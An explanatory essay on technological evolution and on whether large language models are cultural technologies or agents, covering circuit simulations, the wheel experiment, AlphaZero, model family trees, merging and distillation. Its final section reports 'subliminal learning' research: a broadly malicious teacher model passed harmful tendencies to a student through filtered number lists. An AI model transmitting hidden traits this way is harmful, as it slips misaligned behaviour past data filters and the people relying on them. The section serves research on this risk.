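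Arthur tested his idea with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak in a simulation that appeared in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. In the working-paper version, Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, describe a program that invents logic circuits, which turn patterns of 0s and 1s into other patterns. The program normally starts with a single part, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It also has a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding numbers. It then repeats three steps:

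1. It picks between 2 and 12 existing circuits and wires them together at random.
2. It compares the new circuit with the functions on the list.
3. If the circuit comes closer to one of these functions than any earlier circuit did, or does the same job at a lower cost in parts, the program keeps it and can use it as a part from then on.

Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits as complex as one that adds two four-digit binary numbers. With a shorter list of functions useful for addition, it produced an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Such an adder has 16 inputs, which can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, and 9 outputs, which can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns for each input pattern. The number of possible functions is therefore 512 to the power 65,536, which has more than 177,000 digits, and only one of those functions is correct addition. A search that tried whole circuits at random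 would almost certainly never have found it.

The program succeeded because it found simpler circuits first. One of these was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the short list, the program did not find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Partly correct circuits also helped. One computed the two higher digits of a sum correctly but got the lowest digit wrong, and the program later made a two-digit adder by adding parts that corrected the error. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur suggests that radar might likewise not have developed without radio and a demand for radio communication.

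This simulation combined components at random, but Arthur and Polak wrote the list of functions it rewarded. For the version that produced the eight-digit adder, they chose functions they thought useful for building adders. With the broader list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to reach a four-digit adder. Real inventors have no list of the simple devices that will later become parts of complex ones. The pioneers of radio, for example, wanted to send messages, not to detect aircraft. The simulation therefore shows that random combination can build complex devices when something rewards the intermediate stages, but it does not explain where the rewards come from.

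Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, address this gap by letting a society's needs change along with its technology. In their model, each is a string of 0s and 1s, and changes consist of adding, removing or flipping a digit. The match between the two strings, E, runs from 0 to 1. If C_T is the length of the technology string and C_S the length of the needs string, the society's resources are

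R = C_S E − C_T (1 − E).

When both strings have the same length C, this simplifies to R = C(2E − 1). With a match of 0.75, a society has 10 units of resources if its strings are 20 digits long and 100 units if they are 200 digits long. With a match of one half or less, it has none. Further changes use up resources, and most simulated societies ran out and stopped changing. Growth continued indefinitely only in rare cases, when selection for a better match acted on both strings but some random changes also got through. Without random changes, a society whose technology matched its needs perfectly would stop there, because no single change to either string could improve the match.

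The model cannot prove that societies with more needs become richer, because its formula assumes that longer strings offer larger rewards. But even with this assumption, continued growth was rare in the model. Technology's long record of growth therefore needs an explanation beyond having parts to combine.

### The wheel experiment

People choose how to put things together, but they may understand less of what they improve than it seems. In an experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and three colleagues, participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, allowing 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to set spinning, and an uneven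 arrangement can shift the centre of mass so that the wheel starts faster.

The participants were French university students in 14 chains of five, and each had five tries. Everyone except the first person in a chain saw the previous participant's last two arrangements and their results, and payment depended partly on how well the next person did. After their tries, participants took a test of understanding in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

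The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve. On the last try, the first people's wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth people's averaged 145.7, which shortened the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25. The highest possible speed was about 154, so four handovers accounted for about 71% of the possible improvement. Test scores averaged 4.60 out of 10 for the first people and 4.47 for the fifth.

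In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels did not improve any faster, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both properties. The 15 who inherited a theory about only the moment of inertia mostly built balanced wheels, and they understood the centre of mass less well than people who had inherited no theory. The 17 whose theory covered only the centre of mass understood the moment of inertia less well. The incomplete theories had directed people's attention to one property and away from the other.

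The experiment shows that people can improve a device without coming to understand it better, but not that they can do so without foresight. The participants concentrated on arrangements that helped the wheel start quickly, so their intuitions had already excluded many bad designs. They also had an accurate measurement after every try, and only two properties mattered. Each chain had 25 tries, which cost almost nothing. A company that designs nuclear reactors cannot build 25 and keep the best, so it has to rely more on calculation. Together, the circuits and the wheels suggest that good measurement can replace a great deal of understanding when trials are cheap and partial successes are visible.

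### What reproduces when people copy a design

The most obvious objection to the idea that technology evolves is that cornets do not produce cornets. Richard Dawkins's answer in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) was that ideas reproduce, as memes. He counted memes, like genes, as replicators, which must last long enough to be copied, produce copies, and stay almost unchanged over several rounds of copying. The design of a cornet reproduces when another maker learns it, and the instruments are its products, as bodies are the products of genes. This can explain why some ideas spread without benefiting anyone. A chain letter that promises good luck to people who copy it will multiply even though the promise is false.

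It is hard to say where one meme ends and the next begins. The cornet might be one meme, or each valve and bend might be a meme of its own. Buskes, who defends a Darwinian view of culture, thinks memetics takes the comparison with genes too far. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue descent with modification does not require anything like memes. The history of biology supports them, since natural selection was a good explanation even though Darwin knew nothing of genes and his own theory of heredity was wrong.

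The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people copy ideas accurately enough for ideas to be replicators. He argues that people mostly rebuild them. Someone who retells *Little Red Riding Hood* reconstructs the story from what they remember and fills the gaps from general knowledge, rather than repeating the words. Versions may stay alike because human minds fill such gaps in similar ways. Sperber calls the forms toward which people's reconstructions tend "attractors". If he is right, a design can be common because people easily arrive at it, even if it has not been copied more often than its rivals.

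Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied in 2002 with mathematical models. If attractors are strong, learners end up with one of a few forms, which can then compete much as genes do. Even if individuals copy inaccurately, a tradition can be stable when people learn from several teachers and the errors average out.

Sperber's point is also weaker for technology than for stories, because an engineering drawing specifies dimensions and a maker can compare a new part with an old one. In the wheel experiment, participants received the exact positions of the weights. This was enough for the wheels to improve, even though most of their written theories were incomplete or irrelevant.

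### Whether deliberate change overwhelms selection

Gabora accepts that culture evolves but denies that it does so by natural selection. Following the mathematician John von Neumann, she argues that selection needs a self-assembly code, meaning instructions that are both used to build offspring and copied to them. Genes are such a code. Changes to the body during life do not normally enter it, so offspring do not inherit them, and the slow effects of selection can accumulate. Culture has no such code. A city plan, for example, does not produce more city plans. People also alter ideas while thinking about them, and these acquired changes happen so fast that they overwhelm the effects of selection.

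Natural selection can work without a self-assembly code. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tube evolved even though they carried no instructions for building anything else. Technology also does not preserve every acquired change. A dent in one cornet does not appear in the next, because people choose which changes to keep.

Gabora's argument about speed is stronger, and a small calculation shows why. In the earlier example, a variant with a 10% copying advantage took 49 generations to climb from 1% to a majority. Suppose instead that in every generation one in ten of the makers who still use the old design work out the better one for themselves. After n generations, the old design's share is

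0.99 × 0.9ⁿ,

which falls below one half in the seventh generation. Selection starts slowly because there are few copies of the new variant to multiply, whereas independent redesign doesn't need any existing copies.

Selection explains little of an improvement's spread when makers can easily work it out for themselves. It explains more when they have to copy someone who has it, because differences in copying then matter. Buskes is right that foresight and the inheritance of acquired traits do not rule out cumulative selection, but they can make it a minor part of the explanation, and how minor depends on the technology.

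### Evolution or history

In their 1999 essay *Does Culture Evolve?*, the historian Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued that evolutionary theories add nothing to ordinary history. If the only evidence for a practice's superior "cultural fitness" is that it spread, its fitness does not explain why it spread. They also objected that models of individuals who pick up cultural variants leave out power, including laws, armies and economic control.

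The railways of the American South illustrate both complaints. Over about two days in 1886, the companies moved more than 11,000 miles of track to a width that matched northern lines closely enough for trains to run on both. A historian can explain this by describing the companies, their agreement and the trade they hoped to gain, and calling the northern width fitter adds nothing to that explanation.

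An evolutionary approach is more useful where it reveals something missing from the historical record. In 2009 Russell Gray and two colleagues compared basic vocabulary from 400 languages of the Austronesian family, spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island. They inferred that the family began in Taiwan about 5,200 years ago and spread in bursts separated by long pauses. No written records cover most of that period. The method works best where traits pass mainly from ancestor to descendant, and Gray and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing between lineages causes problems. It therefore suits basic words, which languages borrow relatively rarely, better than it suits brass instruments.

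Fracchia and Lewontin's objection is therefore stronger for some subjects than for others. The cornet network shows the borrowing clearly but otherwise adds little to what a historian could learn from dated instruments and patents. Arthur and Polak's result is more valuable because it is general. A historian can describe the steps that led to radar but cannot test what would have happened without them.

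### More deliberate design

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted much of the case for memes but thought that culture had become less Darwinian over time. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he described this change using Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. He suggested that early words and habits spread among people who did not understand why they were useful. With the help of writing and mathematics, people gradually began to reflect on their practices, criticise them and plan better ones. They came to guide more of the variation and do more of the selection themselves.

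The history of ships fits this account. The builders on Groix copied the boats that came back. In the 1870s the British engineer William Froude began towing wax models through a long tank at Torquay to measure the water's resistance. Designers still learned by trial and error, but they could now reject a poor hull before anyone built the ship and risked a crew. Froude also chose what to measure, whereas nobody had chosen the conditions at sea that determined which boats came back.

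Dennett thought the change was incomplete and might not always continue in the same direction. Even brilliant designers still depend on trial and error, and he believed people were entering an age of "post-intelligent design", in which they use automatic searches to find solutions they could not have worked out themselves. Neural networks were among his examples. People who set up such a search decide what counts as success, as Arthur and Polak did with their list, but they may understand the result no better than Derex's students understood their wheels.

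## Whether AI models are a cultural technology

Writing and print change how people learn from one another far more than steam engines or cornets do, though all are products of human culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a *Science* article, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group AI models with writing and print. The four are a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. By "large models" they mean language models and similar systems that handle images and video, and they think it is a mistake to treat these as intelligent agents.

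Their argument has four steps:

1. People depend on information that other people recorded, and technologies such as writing, print, film and internet search give them new ways to reach it.
2. Markets, bureaucracies and elections process information too. They condense what millions of people know and want into prices, statistics and results that others can use.
3. Large models do both. They learn from what people have put on the internet, summarise it, and let users rearrange it.
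4. Agents do something else. They perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models do not.

The first three steps support the claim that large models are a cultural technology. Only the fourth supports the claim that they are not agents, so someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### A lossy summary

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, uses the term "cultural technology" only for a technology that changes how information passes between people. A language model fits this definition because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of letters by earlier applicants, and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

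Farrell and colleagues call the summaries that markets, bureaucracies and models produce "lossy", meaning that a summary leaves things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from it. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. When its price rises, manufacturers know to use less of it, but they cannot tell from the price whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Usually they are better off not having to find out. But the omissions can also do harm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

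A rough calculation shows that language models must be lossy as well. Meta trained the larger version of Llama 3, released in 2024 with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion fragments of words. At around four characters each, these fragments take up about 60 terabytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of that, so they cannot contain most of the exact wording.

On Shalizi's account, the model instead keeps an estimate of which words tend to follow which, smoothed so that contexts that look different can count as similar. Few people have applied for a job looking after jellyfish, but a model asked for an application letter can treat the request like one for a zoo job and produce something sensible. The smoothing also determines which differences between contexts the model ignores.

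Shalizi describes language models using a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored up in words, symbols and habits. The alphabet is an example, since millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks language models offer stored intellect, not creative intelligence.

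### From summaries to power

Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, revisits the argument. It shifts the emphasis from "cultural" to "social", and defines a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. It mostly replaces "summary" with "coarse-graining", a term from the study of complex systems for a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest. The largest addition is a discussion of power, since a description that drops some features will suit certain people better than others.

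Farrell and Shalizi's best example is grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, learned to add just enough good wheat to a poorer batch to lift it into a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grading looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over language models, which will be harder to settle because nobody can say exactly what a model leaves out.

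They do expect it to leave out the unusual. Suppose that 99% of the cases a model handles are common and 1% are rare. Cutting the error rate on common cases by one percentage point improves the average as much as cutting it by 99 points on rare ones, so training for a good average favours the common cases. A benefits officer who gets a strange case can use it to rethink what a rule is for, whereas a program may apply the usual category with full confidence.

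All this helps us think about what AI will do to institutions, but it is not evidence that models lack agency. Farrell and Shalizi point out that every organism coarse-grains. Macaques, which are certainly agents, use signals of submission to keep track of who would win a fight, so they don't have to remember every encounter. The case against agency therefore needs a different argument, and the main candidate is the claim that models can imitate but not innovate.

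### Imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that culture needs both imitation, which passes on what people already know, and innovation, which discovers something new through contact with the world. They expected language models to be good at imitation and poor at innovation, and tested this in two ways.

The first test was about tools. Participants had to draw a circle without a compass, for instance, and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but tracing the teapot would produce a circle. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler. Choosing at random would give 33% on either task.

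| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, did far worse than chance on the problems. As the theory predicts, it was choosing the wrong object by association rather than guessing. GPT-4's result fits the theory less well. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Affordances* that its score was closer to the children's than the children's was to the adults', and nobody concludes from the gap between children and adults that children cannot innovate.

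Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 harder problems of the same kind, each with two tempting wrong objects, and tested newer models. In their second experiment, people chose correctly 88.2% of the time and GPT-3.5 46.7%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 81.3%, or 86.0% when prompted to assess each object separately, which was not significantly different from the human score. In the first experiment, GPT-4o identified a wig as a substitute for a broom every time, while GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-4o did badly on cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife because it rated a ruler too blunt and favored a peeler, whereas most people chose the ruler.Knowing that a ruler would work may come from handling things, but one problem in 20 is weak evidence for that.

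Both sets of problems are also limited because the right object was always on the list. Children can invent a tool only years after they can use a similar one that someone has shown them, and *Lomekwi* (2026) notes that tests in which models must invent tools are still rare. The scores show that newer models can choose an object for what it could do rather than for what it is associated with, but not that a model would have thought of the teapot if it had not been listed.

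The second test of Yiu and colleagues used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule any one blicket is enough, and under an "and" rule it takes two together. The machine and the word are invented, so nobody can rely on what they have heard from others. Four-year-olds worked out the rules by playing with the machine. Several language models were given a written account of what the children had seen, but failed to work out the rules. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) similarly found that causal reasoning was the weakest area of Google's model LaMDA, and suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring the world and not only language.

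In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, again including Gopnik, let the models explore. Adults and six language models chose which of four objects to put on a machine, saw whether it switched on, and stopped testing when they were ready to answer. Any set of objects could be the active one, under either rule, so there were 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible explanations. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities, so even an ideal series would take about five tests.

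GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, found both the objects and the rule in all 24 of its trials with an "or" rule and in 22 of 24 with an "and" rule. Among the adults, 48 of 51 succeeded with "or" and 34 of 51 with "and". In its successful "and" trials, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for the successful adults. The other models did worse with "and" rules, and the weakest, DeepSeek's chat model, solved only one trial in 24. GPT-5's trials covered just six different arrangements, four times each, so they are weaker evidence than results from the same number of independent people.

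Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the best human explorers. The comparison means little for accuracy, because the researchers chose the best humans by their perfect answers. But those people did need fewer tests, 8.5 on average.

According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier studies found that language-model agents reliably infer "or" rules but fail on "and" rules. Adults tend to show the same pattern, while young children do not. This could be a bias that the models picked up from adult writing, but "or" rules are also easier to discover, since seeing one object start the machine by itself is almost enough to establish the rule.

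The 2023 results therefore applied to the models of that year. They do not show a fixed limit on what a system trained on human text can discover, at least when it can run its own tests on a small, well-defined problem.

### AlphaZero

Some AI systems do not learn from human records. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Its engineers gave it the rules and had it play against itself. An automatic procedure kept adjusting its neural network to predict the winner more accurately and to favour moves that a search ahead had found to be good. For chess, it trained for nine hours and played 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

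AlphaZero shows that not all AI consists of what people have recorded, but it does not refute Farrell and colleagues, whose thesis is about large models. Yiu and colleagues had already said that systems which learn by acting and observing the results come closer to seeking the truth than language models do, although the ones they tried on the blicket machine were very limited. Farrell and Shalizi likewise set aside uses of AI such as predicting protein shapes.

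AlphaZero is cultural in the broad sense that people invented chess and wrote the program, but a steam engine is cultural in that sense too. On Shalizi's narrower definition, AlphaZero is not a cultural technology, because it does not pass on what people know. It was instead a source of new knowledge for strong players, who studied its games. In 2019 the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book about what they had learned from those games.

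AlphaZero could learn this way because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and every game has a definite result. The random circuits and the rolling wheels in the previous section improved under similar conditions. Most of life does not offer these conditions; a doctor, for example, cannot treat the same patient over and over to learn which treatment works best.

### Agents that work for hours

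Developers now also train language models by trial and error, on tasks where software can check the result. This gives some reason to doubt that a model reproduces what people have written. Shalizi acknowledges such training in a footnote, describing it as a way of "tilting" the model away from the text it learned from.

The mathematics of a common method shows how far tilting can go. Trainers reward success but penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. If the original model gives an answer y with probability p(y), the reward for that answer is r(y), and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result is a model that gives it with probability

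q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). If that factor is 1,000, a model that used to succeed once in 1,000 attempts will succeed about half the time.

This formula supports part of each side's case. An answer that the original model could never have given also has a probability of zero in the new model, so the new model still works with material that came from people. But how often it gives an answer now depends both on how often people wrote something like it and on whether the answer works.

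The other change is that these models act. In a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell explains their limits by saying that they are immersed in human text and have no direct contact with the world it describes. But a model that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program has some contact with a world outside its training text, even if that world is a computer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Because such an agent's weights stay fixed, it loses most of what it finds out when the task ends, unless it saves notes or its developer trains a model on the record. To that extent, it revises its beliefs much less than a person does.

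Shalizi denies that language models have beliefs and desires, and writes that they do not have goals even in the way a thermostat has one. He says that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This is plausible for a model that just continues text, but much less plausible for a system that runs the model in a loop with tools. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to close the gap. A coding agent follows the same pattern when it checks its program against a set of tests and keeps changing the program until it passes, though it has far more ways of closing the gap. The agent may only be playing the part of a programmer, as another of the readings in Farrell's post suggests, but it can still delete real files.

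One of the better replies from defenders of the cultural technology view comes from Farrell and Shalizi, who say that language models become a "hot mess" the longer they reason, and that making them larger does not readily fix this. If so, models should be poor agents on long tasks. METR's estimate suggests that by 2026 they could still finish many long tasks, though it is based on tasks with a clear outcome, and models may do worse on messier ones. Even if models do become incoherent, that would not show that they aren't agents, since people who lose track of their reasoning are still agents.

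The second reply is that Farrell and colleagues require an agent to design new goals, whereas a coding agent gets its task from a user. It does set itself smaller goals, such as finding out why a test failed, but these serve the one it was given. Present systems fall short of this stricter standard, or at least nobody has shown that they meet it. A guard dog also falls short, but its owner still has to think about what it might do. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the full set of abilities.

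### The mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Next Web* reported OpenAI's warning that the proofs not written in Lean could contain errors.

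If even a fair share of the results are new and correct, it is hard to argue that large models only pass on what people already know. A Lean check is good evidence that a proof is correct, because it does not depend on how convincing the text sounds. It does not show that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that the result is new, or that it is interesting. Mathematicians will need time to settle these questions.

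Defenders could say that the model recombined theorems and methods that people had published. Farrell and colleagues expected something like this, and hoped that large models would reveal connections in human knowledge that no single person could see. But if recombining is not innovation, then on Brian Arthur's account of technology, people seldom innovate either.

They could also say that proving a theorem takes no understanding, and cite an example from AI's own history. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program, but did not yet have a computer to run it on. Shalizi recounts that they handed out the program's parts on index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who proved the theorems by following the cards. The children, aged nine to thirteen, did not have to understand the proof. However,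 Newell and Simon had written the cards, whereas nobody wrote the procedure a language model uses to find a proof.

The more convincing reply is that mathematics resembles chess, because a proof is right or wrong whatever happens in the world, and a computer can often check it. Yiu and colleagues were thinking of innovation that responds to a changing environment, such as a new tool or a new theory of how something works. A model's success in mathematics doesn't show how well it would do where experiments are slow and the results ambiguous.

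### Made of culture and able to act

Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It would be one if nothing could be both a social technology and an agent. But they describe bureaucracy as a social technology, and a tax office assesses people, fines them and takes them to court. They would answer that the officials act, and that calling the office an agent is a manner of speaking. That answer does not work for an AI system that sends an email no person decided to send, even though someone set it the task and may be responsible for the result.

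*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), which shares at least one author with the *Science* article, still describes AI as a distinct cultural and social technology and rejects the comparison with human minds. It adds that the same model is both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". An actor in this sense need not have goals, since a printing press can change a culture too. But the paper also discusses agents that people build to take part in social life, and the word fits those agents more literally.

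The terms "cultural technology" and "agent" describe different aspects of an AI model. "Cultural technology" refers to where the model's abilities came from and how it affects the exchange of information among people. This term is more useful for considering whether writing will become more uniform, or how authors and AI companies will divide the income from work that both depend on. "Agent" refers to what the model does once it is running, so that term is more useful for deciding how much access to give it and how closely to watch it.

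Shalizi jokes that worrying about language models getting out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. Unlike a card catalogue, though, a language model with the right tools can order books, write to other libraries and rearrange its own records.

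## What AI systems inherit and learn from one another

Language models learn mostly from people, but they also inherit and learn a good deal from one another. Developers copy a model's weights and alter them, train one model on text that another produced, and let running models exchange messages. Some of this resembles genetic inheritance, some resembles the spread of culture, and one effect has no good counterpart in either.

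### Family trees of models

Many developers publish their models' weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records of 1.86 million models there. Publishers often state which model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of Granite's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned and thirteen were quantised, meaning that they store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some lines elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

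A fine-tuned model inherits whatever its parent model acquired in training. The closest thing in biology is a plant cutting. In 1929 a Texas grower found red grapefruit on one branch of a tree whose other fruit was pink, and grafts from that branch produced the Ruby Red variety. A change that arose during one tree's life passed to its descendants because people copied the altered part directly. Copying a model's weights resembles this kind of genetic inheritance, and it too is done by people.

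Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata as its DNA, comparing the tags that give its task, licence, languages and software rather than its weights. The more two models' tags overlapped, the more similar they were judged to be, and rare tags counted for more. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as one would expect. But two models derived from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent.

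Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose that each child changes a certain tag with probability m, independently of its siblings. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. If all the changes go in the same direction, two siblings match when both have kept the tag or both have changed it, which has probability

(1 − m)² + m².

This is larger than 1 − m only if m is more than one half. On these assumptions, siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only in tags that most children change, and change in the same way.

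Licences changed in 15% of the 320,065 recorded cases, so they probably contribute little to the result, unless the changes were concentrated in a few large families. A likelier cause is fine-tuning software that fills in the same standard text for everyone. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and derived models' documentation was about half as long as that of their parent models. The study therefore relies on descriptions of models, which may not reflect what the models can do. For example, a model that loses its French tag may still write good French.

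When licences did change, 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering, which began mostly with restrictive licences such as the one for Google's Gemma and ended with more open ones. Some publishers were apparently ignoring the terms of the model they had started from. Yet *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fully open licences were losing share of downloads to licences with rules about acceptable use. Both findings can be true if a few restricted models get most of the downloads while their many little-used descendants carry open licences. As with the large and small individuals in Godfrey-Smith's example, changes between parent and child can cancel the effect of differences in success.

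### Merging two models

Developers can also merge two lines of models. In the simplest method, two developers fine-tune copies of the same model for different purposes, and a third averages the corresponding weights of the two copies. The resulting model often has some of both abilities. Averaging usually fails if the two models were trained separately from different random starting weights. A unit that responds to dates in one network may be in the same position as a unit that responds to verbs in the other, so the average of the two is useless for either job.

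In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two models fine-tuned for mathematics, all three descended from the same base model. A search program tried many ways of combining them. The best of the three original models solved 30% of the problems in a Japanese mathematics test, and the merged model solved 52%.

Laufer and colleagues compare merging with sexual reproduction, though they left merging out of their analysis, partly because it is still rare. Both usually need partners with a recent common ancestor. But a child inherits each gene whole from one parent or the other, whereas averaging blends the parents' weights. Many naturalists of Darwin's time believed that heredity worked by blending, and in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that this was a problem for natural selection, because a useful new trait would be diluted at every mating. If models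 paired at random and only their averages survived, the variance in each weight would halve every generation. Developers avoid this by keeping the parents' files, choosing the pairs deliberately and discarding poor results, and in these ways merging is more like the work of the cornet makers than like mating.

### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer who cannot access a model's weights, or who wants a smaller model, can train a new model, called the student, on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015 with an experiment on handwritten digits. The teacher gave each image a probability of being each digit, so a badly written 2 might also get a small probability of being a 3. They trained a student on these probabilities but removed every picture of a 3. The student could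 learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to images of other digits, but after one adjustment to how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

An AI model can also learn from plain text that another model has written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. The smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They therefore inherited their weights from one company's model and learned their way of reasoning from another's, which is horizontal transmission. So far this looks like culture, since a pupil can learn from a teacher's essays without being a relative, and learns only what the essays contain.

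### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that some students learn more than that. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love owls.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and a program threw away any answer that contained anything but numbers.
3. They trained a student on 10,000 of these answers. The student started as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about owls.
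4. They asked the student, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% before training to more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, its student gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

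The numbers don't seem to contain a message that a reader could decode. When Cloud and colleagues put them in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it developed no fondness for owls. Training also mostly failed to pass on the fondness when the teacher and student were different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had apparently started from the same weights, were an exception.

A little algebra shows why a common start matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let g be the list of numbers saying how much the output rises when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ, where the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Training the student to imitate this output changes its weights by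 a small multiple of g(g·Δ). To see whether this takes the student toward the teacher, compare the direction of the change with Δ:

Δ·g(g·Δ) = (g·Δ)².

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two start from different weights, the teacher's output depends on a different g, and the square becomes a product of unrelated numbers. That product can be negative, so a small step can move the student away from the teacher.

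This explains why the student's weights move toward the teacher's, but not directly why its abilities do. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a small network that reads digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had extra outputs that the teacher was never trained to use. The student learned to imitate only these extra outputs, on images of random noise, and became much better than chance at reading digits it had never seen. For an idealised case with one training step, they proved that imitation cannot push the student's answers the wrong way if the student and teacher start with the same weights. Real training takes many steps, so the mathematics helps explain the effect in language models but does not guarantee it.

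Researchers disagree over how often subliminal learning would happen in practice. Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights, developers often train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Its rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they adjusted every weight. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one comparison, a student model named the wolf 50% of the time when given the instruction used in its training, 20% when told that it was ChatGPT, and 13% with no instruction. The untrained model named the wolf 9% of the time.

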